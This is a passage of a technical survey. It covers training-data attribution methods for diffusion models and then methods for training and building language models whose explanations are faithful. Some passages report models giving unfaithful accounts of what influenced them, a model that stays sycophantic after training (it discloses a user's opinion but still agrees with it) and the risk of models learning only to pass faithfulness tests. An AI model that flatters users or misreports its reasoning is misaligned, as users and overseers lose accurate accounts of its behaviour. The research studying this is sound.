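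Gradients at some denoising steps can also be so much longer than the others that they largely determine the ranking. Suppose gradients have a length of 10 at a high noise level and 1 at a low one. Training image A's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the output's at high noise and 0 at low noise, so the dot products add up to 10 · 10 · 0.1 = 10. For training image B, the similarities are 0 and 0.9, which gives 1 · 1 · 0.9 = 0.9. A ranks far above B, although its gradient hardly resembles the output's at either level. Scaling all gradients to the same length reverses the order.

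The loss may also change without a visible change in the picture. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) therefore test methods on the pictures themselves. They take the 2% of training images that a method ranks highest for each of a set of outputs, remove all of these images together, retrain the model, and generate the pictures again from the same starting noise. The score measures how well the resulting changes can be told apart from the changes after removing an equal number of random images. A score of 0.5 means no better than random, and 1 means perfect separation.

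### An unjustified choice that works better

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), Zheng and colleagues reported that choices without theoretical support gave better attributions. TRAK usually compares gradients of the denoising loss. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's output, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests on generated images, D-TRAK had an LDS of 11% on CIFAR-10, against 2% for TRAK, and 17% on CelebA, against 7%.

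Liu, Serrà and colleagues argue that the loss is the wrong thing to trace, because a model's noise predictions determine what it generates. They changed which quantity their own method traces and kept the rest of the method the same. In the retraining test on CIFAR-10, tracing the loss scored 0.757, tracing D-TRAK's squared output scored 0.814, and tracing the plain sum of the outputs scored 0.835.

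This supports their argument as far as pictures are concerned, but it can't fully explain the original result. The LDS for diffusion models measures how well a method predicts the loss, and D-TRAK did better at that too. A possible reason is that training pushes the gradient of the loss, but not that of the output, towards zero, so what remains of the loss gradient for a given image may mostly reflect the random noise. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in text, where tokens that the model already predicts well have very small loss gradients.

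Other departures from the exact derivation also helped or made little difference. When Liu, Serrà and colleagues restored the gradients' original lengths, the score fell from 0.835 to 0.783. Using separate noise for each image lowered it to 0.758. Two correction terms that the derivation requires changed the score by at most 0.003.

### Unlearning the generated image

Influence functions with K-FAC have been adapted to diffusion models, but an alternative is to make the model forget the generated image and see which training images it then reconstructs worse. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe this method, which Wang and others had introduced in 2024. It first changes the parameters θ so as to raise the loss on the generated image g:

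θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(g, θ)

Here α is the step size, N is the number of training images, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned. The score of a training image z is

L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

For a small step, this is approximately (α/N) ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(g, θ), the same kind of product as in an influence function. The program measures the change in each training image's loss directly and doesn't need to store any gradients, but it has to run the changed model on every training image for each new output.

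To avoid this computation, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the method's rankings. They generated 5,000 images and, for each one, ranked 10,000 likely training images with an improved version of unlearning that uses EK-FAC for F. The small network converts image and caption features into a vector, and a fast search finds the training images with the most similar vectors.

They compared the methods on a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the 4,000 highest-ranked photographs, retrained the model and generated the image again. Generating an image took 21.5 seconds. In this table, a larger increase in loss and a lower similarity both mean that the removed photographs mattered more:

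| Method | Time per output | Storage | Increase in loss (× 10⁻³) | CLIP similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.47 | 0.785 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 7.05 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 9.59 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning, improved | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 10.70 | 0.580 |
| Similar images (DINO) | 12 milliseconds | 354 MB | 8.06 | 0.627 |
| Fast imitation of unlearning | 19 milliseconds | 354 MB | 9.35 | 0.605 |

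The fast version kept much of the accuracy of unlearning with a tiny fraction of the computation. But a plain search for similar images was nearly as accurate, even though it used DINO, an image-recognition network that uses no information about the generator. So on this dataset, a training image's resemblance to the generated image was a fairly good guide to its influence.

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Stable Diffusion, where retraining would have taken too much compute. They could only check whether the fast version reproduced the rankings from unlearning, and only among 100,000 candidates that a similarity search had selected for each output. These checks don't show whether the rankings were right.

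### Matching patches without the model

Zhao and colleagues turn Kamb and Ganguli's theory into an attribution method. They add noise to the generated image and, at each position, use the theory's weights to compare the surrounding patch with every patch in the training data. A training image's score is the sum of the weights of its 100 best patches at each position, averaged over five noise levels. The method needs the training data but not the model.

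These are the LDS results for generated images:

| Method | CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| TRAK | 5.8% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Patch matching | 15.9% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| D-TRAK | 18.8% | 11.1% | 16.8% |

Patch matching, which had no access to the model, scored higher than TRAK, though all the scores were low. In a retraining test, removing the 1,000 training images that patch matching ranked highest changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more than removing the images D-TRAK chose. However, removing D-TRAK's images lowered CLIP similarity slightly more.

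The best patch size grew with the noise, and little useful signal remained at the highest noise levels. This fits the idea that a model forms large shapes before details. But because the method doesn't use the model, it gives the same scores for a network that memorised its data and one that didn't. Zhao and colleagues accept this and say the method measures something closer to perceived similarity than to causation.

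### Measuring the change in the predictions

The method of Liu, Serrà and colleagues, from September 2026, tries to estimate how much the model's predictions around the generated image would change without a given training image:

average of ‖s(x) − s₋z(x)‖²

where x is a noisy version of the generated image, s is the direction in which the full model would denoise it, and s₋z is the direction after retraining without z. TID, as they call the method, approximates this with gradients and K-FAC. Because of the square, a high score means that z mattered but not whether it made the picture more or less likely.

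TID has to process the training data again for every output. A second version, TIDE, learns to reproduce its rankings from the diffusion model's internal vectors and takes milliseconds, less than generating the picture. These are the averages over four measures of image similarity in the retraining test:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar images (DINO) | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
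| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| MUCS (unlearning, 2026) | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

No method did best in every comparison. On MS-COCO, DINO beat TID when CLIP similarity was the only measure (0.811 against 0.788), perhaps because removing images that look like the output removes its subject. The test also removes the top images for all outputs together, so an output may change because images selected for a different one were removed.

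### Regions and concepts

Patch matching adds up weights over positions, so we can trace one part of a generated image, such as a dog, by summing over only the positions it covers. Zhao and colleagues show which patches of a training image matched which part of the output, but they give examples and don't test how accurate these local matches are.

A region still mixes the object with its style. Zhang and colleagues separate these by comparing two prompts that differ in one factor. They track how the difference develops over the denoising steps for the output and for each training image, and rank the training images by how closely they match the output. To test the method, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate a red triangle, which was not in its training data. When they asked about shape, 92% of the top ten training images were triangles,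 and when they asked about colour, 94% were red. D-TRAK, which gives one ranking for the whole picture, returned almost only red shapes, and just 1% of its top ten were triangles.

The method did less well with objects in paintings. On a set with five styles, its first choice matched the style in 90% of cases but the object in only 30%. These figures measure how often labels match, so they don't establish that the selected images influenced the output. A training image of a red circle counts equally whether the model learned the colour from it or would be almost the same without it. Zhang and colleagues list stronger causal validation as future work.

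### Dividing credit among contributors

Payment would usually go to an artist or a picture agency for a whole collection. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates each contributor's Shapley value, which here is how much adding that contributor's images changes some measure of the model's outputs, on average.

The method uses the existing model and changes only the prompts, which avoids training a model for every group of contributors. For example, it imitates a model trained only on Monet and Cézanne by generating images from prompts that each name one of the two painters. It does this for several hundred groups, fits decision trees to the results and calculates the Shapley values from the trees.

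In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 5,000 post-impressionist paintings by 258 artists and used another model to measure the average aesthetic score of its outputs. Evaluating one group took about 11 minutes, compared with 129 minutes for fine-tuning, which reduced the computation for the 700 groups they used from 63 days to 5. The LDS was 39%, while adding up the scores of individual images with TRAK or D-TRAK gave slightly negative LDS values. Removing the top fifth of the artists lowered the aesthetic score by 7.7%.

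The shortcut assumes that the images for "Cézanne" would look much the same if the model had never seen the other artists. It therefore gives their paintings no credit for what the model learned from them about painting in general. Lu and colleagues checked the assumption against actual fine-tuning and found moderate errors, somewhat larger than the differences between two fine-tuning runs with different seeds. But Stable Diffusion had probably learned a lot about these painters in its original training, and the test doesn't account for that.

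The same method can find the source of an unwanted pattern. A model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals produced pictures in which signs of male sex and melanoma were correlated (0.21). SurrogateSHAP attributed this mainly to one hospital, where many of the images contained dark hair. The correlation almost disappeared when the researchers left out that hospital's images.

### What could support a claim for payment?

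If a model repeatedly generates a near-copy of a photograph from different seeds, and the photograph is in the training data, that is much better evidence of copying than an influence score. An influence score could even weaken the photographer's claim, because if the training data contains 100 copies of the photograph, the score for each may be close to zero.

A claim to a share of the revenue depends on how much an image influenced the output, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Wang and colleagues point out that their fast method learns only the order of the training images, not how much each one contributed or how widely the influence is spread. The retraining tests remove hundreds or thousands of images at once, so they can show that a group mattered, but not that the output would have changed without one particular picture, even one ranked third.

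Shapley values add up to a total, but SurrogateSHAP's values are for the outputs as a whole, so they can't divide the price of one image. They also depend on the chosen measure. If the measure is the average aesthetic score, an artist whose paintings lower it gets a negative value, even if users often ask for that artist's style.

Cost also limits the choice of method. According to Wang and colleagues, platforms typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image, which wouldn't pay for two hours on a graphics processor. The methods that take milliseconds are affordable, but they imitate slower estimates and inherit their errors. Liu, Serrà and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

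Most claimants would also lack access to the model. Patch matching works without the model if they can get the training data, but it would rank the training images even for a picture that a person had painted, so it can't prove that a model used anyone's photograph.

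## Can a model be trained or built so that its explanations hold?

Training can make a model's explanations much better at predicting how its answers would change, but mainly for the kinds of change used in training. Another approach is to build the model so that some explanations follow directly from its arithmetic. These explanations can be exact, but they cover only part of the computation.

### Training the written reasoning

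Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning from which an outsider can predict their answer to a changed question. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, turns the hint experiments into a training loop:

1. Add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. The same question without the hint is the counterfactual.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the version with the hint and the reasoning and answer it produced. The simulator predicts the model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
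4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, for example to state that the hint influenced it. Allow up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model on the results and repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant, the loss in step 5 is

−R · log p(faithful reasoning) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful reasoning))

so training makes faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

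In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agrees with her, but gives the opposite answer when the prompt leaves out her opinion. After training, the model first reasons that eating the donut was wrong and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Its answer is still sycophantic, because the method rewards it for disclosing the influence of a hint such as her opinion, not for resisting it.

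On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. The models' accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 percentage points.

### Training what the user reads

An explanation in a model's reasoning doesn't help a user who sees only the final answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of uninfluential ones that it doesn't. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer, which is no better than chance.

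The CREDIT method trains a model to end each response with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Suppose a user suggests "Lyon" and the model answers "Lyon". CREDIT reruns the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model answers "Lyon" at most once, the suggestion counts as influential and the line should name it. If the model answers "Lyon" three or four times, the line should say "none". Cases with exactly two are discarded. CREDIT then corrects the line, leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged, and trains the model on the result.

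This raised balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four open models tested reached 0.85 to 0.90. Eleven frontier models, which the researchers prompted but did not train, scored 0.50 to 0.66 on a larger set of questions. GPT-5.5 attributed its answer to the suggestion in 55% of the cases where the suggestion had changed the answer, and in 23% of the cases where it hadn't.

However, a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scored 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked only at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can't do better than chance. CREDIT still separated influential from uninfluential suggestions for every model and question set. About one response in six was wrong, mostly because the model confused agreement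 with dependence.

As in other ablations, repeated information can make the label misleading. If the user and a search result both give "Lyon", the label may be "none", even though the model might not have answered "Lyon" if both were missing.

### Training explanations from single words

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used attribution scores to build the training examples. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and chose the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to list that word, blank it out, or replace it with one that supports a different answer. They did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2.

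An explanation passed if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. These are the pass rates for the larger model before and after training:

| Form of explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Whether a sentence follows | Topic of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blanking it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
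| Replacing it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

When several words support the same answer, an explanation can name the most important one and still fail the test, so the low rates don't mean that most of the explanations named the wrong word. In a sample of the training tweets, blanking out the most influential word changed only 30.4% of the larger model's answers. Because there were only two possible answers, blanking out any other single word couldn't have changed the rest. The 25.5% for listing a word on tweets is therefore not far from the best possible score.

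### Changing the explanation or changing the answer

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general framework for this kind of training. Ordinary training scores each answer on its own, but whether an explanation holds depends on how the model answers at least one other question. They therefore add a term for consistency between answers:

ordinary objective + λ · average of φ

Here φ is 0 if a set of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. To test a chain of thought for consistency, one would change the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so there is no measured gain.

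Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy φ in useless ways, for example by always giving cautious answers that never contradict each other. They keep the ordinary objective partly to prevent this. They also warn that people who judge consistency may reward explanations that merely sound persuasive.

Training can make a model's explanations and behaviour more consistent by changing either one. If a model answers "Lyon" and wrongly claims it would have answered "Paris" had page 1 named Paris, training could correct the claim or make it true. Either result could be useful, but changing the behaviour doesn't explain why the original model answered "Lyon".

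Both effects seem to occur in practice. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied counterfactuals, such as a question with "most" changed to "least", but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The reasoning became more informative on two of four datasets. On questions about law and everyday ethics, however, the gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning.

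### Does the model only learn the test?

A model trained to pass a faithfulness test may learn habits that work only on that test. For example, it might learn to mention every professor in the prompt. Hase and Potts, like Zhou and colleagues, count false claims of influence as errors, which penalises this habit. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on the same closing lines, but shuffled them between examples. That model stayed at chance, so learning the format alone doesn't explain CREDIT's results.

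Tests on new material are more informative. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of hint out of training, then tested gpt-oss-120b on them. Its score, which combines detection and false alarms, reached 81% when training included rewritten reasoning, but levelled off at around 67% when the model had to find faithful reasoning by trial and error. Training the smaller gpt-oss-20b on academic questions raised its score by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.

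For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a code comment that marks an answer as incorrect. The improvement also did not transfer between the hints and the more varied counterfactuals.

CREDIT's results are also mixed. Models trained on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers partly improved at attribution for types of input they had not seen in training, such as question metadata and claims of expertise. But training on user suggestions alone made attribution worse for the other types, as we would expect if the model had learned something about suggestions rather than a general way to identify what it had used.

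Doi and colleagues found that training carried over to new tasks mainly when the model explained itself by listing words. Training on tweets raised the larger model's pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. Training on one form of explanation also improved the others. In reply to the objection that the model learns the test, they point out that the model trained on tweets named words such as "hate" and "can't" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This rules out a fixed list of words, but it is weak evidence for self-knowledge. A model that named the word most typical of its answer would produce much the same lists, and a person who had never used the model might too.

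For some purposes, it is enough to train a model to pass a specific test of its explanations. If the model can reliably predict, on new questions, whether removing a user's suggestion would change its answer, those predictions are useful however it produces them. The risk is that readers will also trust its explanations of influences that the training didn't cover.

### Building the explanation into the model

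Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because developers never trained the models to support them. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** its scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model, within a stated margin of error.
- **Validity:** the model must have been trained for those interventions.

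If an attribution gives a word a score of 2, for example, removing the word should lower the answer's logit by about 2. The second condition addresses the problem that a prompt with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data.

Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so replacing "Lyon" in a prompt with a mask gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Ordinary left-to-right models usually aren't trained on masked input.

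Steerling also has a concept module between its last layer and the matrix that produces the logits. The module splits the vector h at each position into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone of writing. The researchers labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts to train this part. The second, u, is a similar sum over concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Because the last matrix is linear, the logit for "Lyon" splits in the same way:

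logit = k · w + u · w + ε · w

where w is the matrix's row for "Lyon". If a named concept contributes 2.0 to a logit of 4.0, removing it and keeping everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2.0. Agreement is therefore perfect for this intervention.

The parts add up exactly because ε is defined as the remainder, so they would do so whatever the concepts were. The split is informative only if the named concepts match their labels and account for much of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues encourage this by training the concepts on labelled text and sometimes dropping ε during training, so that the model can't rely on it. But their measure of how much the concepts explain counts named and unnamed ones together. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and ε contributed 0.5, 9.0 and 0.5, the measure would be 95%, although the named concepts supplied only 5%.

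The split also doesn't explain why a concept was active. To explain that, Steerling scores the prompt's words with integrated gradients, starting from the mask. The mask appeared in training, but the points between the mask and a real word are blends that did not. The scores also don't have to predict the effect of removing a single word, as the earlier example of two sentences about Lyon showed. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests the scores for prompt words.

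Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble an output. Madsen and colleagues are explicit that this measures similarity and not influence.

### What does it cost?

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. On average, its benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't show how much the concept module lowered its scores, because the models probably also differed in data and design.

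A better comparison comes from smaller models that the researchers trained with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how performance improves with scale, and conclude that the module's performance penalty doesn't grow. The fitted curves show the models with the module improving faster. The researchers attribute this to the large concept library putting the smallest models at a disadvantage. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. The evidence suggests a modest penalty at 8 billion parameters, but any estimate for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

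### Gated attention

A smaller change to a model's design can remove the need for attention sinks. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned gate:

output = g · Σ αᵢvᵢ

where αᵢ and vᵢ are the usual weights and value vectors, and g lies between 0 and 1. (Some versions use a separate gate for each entry of the output.) A head with nothing to add can then set g close to 0 instead of putting its weight on the first token.

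A map without a sink isn't necessarily more faithful. In the earlier example, a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "Lyon" and 0.02 to "office". A gated head could give nothing to the first token, 0.80 to "Lyon" and 0.20 to "office", and then multiply the result by a gate of g = 0.1. It would pass on the same amounts as the ordinary head, 0.08 of the value vector for "Lyon" and 0.02 of the one for "office". But a plot of its raw weights would make it look as if the head relied heavily on "Lyon". Dropping the first token from the ordinary head's map and rescaling the rest is misleading in the same way.

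Any map of a gated model should therefore include the gate. Even then, the disappearance of the attention sink would not show that the map is faithful. To test that, we would have to train two models that differ only in whether they have gates, and compare how well their maps predict the effects of removing words.

### Image models

Image diffusion models don't produce written explanations that could be trained for faithfulness, so changing their design is more promising. Steerling combines named and unnamed concepts, an approach that builds on a 2024 proposal by Ismail and colleagues for generative models in general. A similar module could split an image model's noise prediction into contributions from concepts such as "dog" and "beach".

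Removing the whole prompt from an image model usually meets the validity condition already. To make guidance work, developers usually replace some captions with an empty one during training, so the model learns to generate images without a prompt. This training doesn't prepare it for losing a single word's vector after the text encoder has processed the whole prompt.

Agreement would be harder to achieve because, even if a concept's contribution to one noise prediction were exact, removing the concept would change the partly denoised image and therefore every later prediction. To find out whether the scores explain the finished picture, we would still have to remove the concept at every step, keep the seed fixed, and compare the result with the original image.
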